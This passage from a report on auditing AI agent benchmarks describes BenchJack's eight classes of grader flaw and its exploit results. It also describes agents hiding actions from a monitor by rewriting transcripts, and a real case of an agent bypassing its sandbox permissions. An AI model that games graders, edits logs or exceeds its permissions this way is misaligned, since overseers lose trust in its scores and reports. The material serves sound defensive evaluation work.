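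Reading transcripts, as the auditing agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge does, is a reasonable check for cheating that leaves visible traces, but the audited agent shouldn't be able to edit the transcripts. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh hid two actions from a simple keyword detector by rewriting a transcript stored on the agent's side. A signed log on the host machine still showed both actions.

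### Auditing a benchmark before anyone uses it

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which attacks a benchmark before it goes into use. Its coding agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the places where an agent's output reaches the grader, and tries to build an exploit that scores well without doing any of the tasks.

It looks for eight classes of flaw:

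- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs code that the agent supplied.
- The agent's answer can influence a language-model judge as if it were an instruction.
- The grader accepts loose text matches.
- The grading logic skips a necessary check.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have written.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need.

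BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. The results show what a deliberate attacker with the grading code could do and don't describe how ordinary agents behaved.

A coding agent patched the flaws in each benchmark, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining flaws to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader together, which patches to individual flaws don't change.

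They continued with the four benchmarks that had better isolation. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of tasks were exploitable on each, and none were on WebArena and OSWorld as far as BenchJack could find, though other exploits may exist. A designer should also check that honest solutions still pass after each repair, since a grader that rejects every solution would also show no exploits.

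Zheng and colleagues' measurements support moving the grader to a separate environment. That change alone would have closed the relevant routes in 82% to 95% of the tasks in their collection that were exposed to hidden-data leaks, tampering, undeclared submissions or untrusted scores. It would not have fixed graders that treated a failure as a success or accepted work that missed the point of the task.

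A simple test from Wang and colleagues' checklist catches some of those remaining faults. The designer runs an agent that returns an empty answer to every task. If the agent scores above zero on a task, the grading of that task is flawed.

### What each method misses

BenchJack also misses some known exploit routes. When Zheng and colleagues ran it on tasks from their collection, it found the complete route for 23% to 94% of known exploits, depending on the benchmark. BenchShield's pre-run check found the complete route for 77% to 100%. The comparison may favour BenchShield, because the researchers turned off BenchJack's exploit-building stage and translated its findings into BenchShield's categories.

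The methods also differ in what they can observe:

| Problem | Unpassable case | BenchShield | BenchJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate copies the whole leaked key | Detects it if the planted answer is in the leaked file | Can link the copying to the score | Can find the exposed key, but not who used it |
| A candidate copies a few answers | Often misses it | Can detect it if the records show the access | Can find the exposed key, but not who used it |
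| A weakness in the sandbox software lets an agent bypass its permissions | Misses it unless the planted answer leaks | Can detect it during the run | Misses it if the benchmark's files don't show it |
| A candidate overfits through repeated scores | Usually misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

In one real case, an agent used the sandbox's own management software to put its answer in a folder it had no permission to change. The grader rejected the file, so the agent gained nothing. The weakness did not appear in any of the task's files, and other benchmarks using the same sandbox would have it too.

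BenchShield works only with tasks converted to one evaluation system, so a company with its own evaluator would have to adapt either the evaluator or BenchShield. Its checks of recorded events take under two minutes and need no language model, but a full audit costs $5 to $10 per run. Auditing one run from each of 200 candidates would cost $1,000 to $2,000. It would be cheaper to run the basic checks on every candidate and the full audit only on those the loop is about to promote, before later candidates can inherit a leak.
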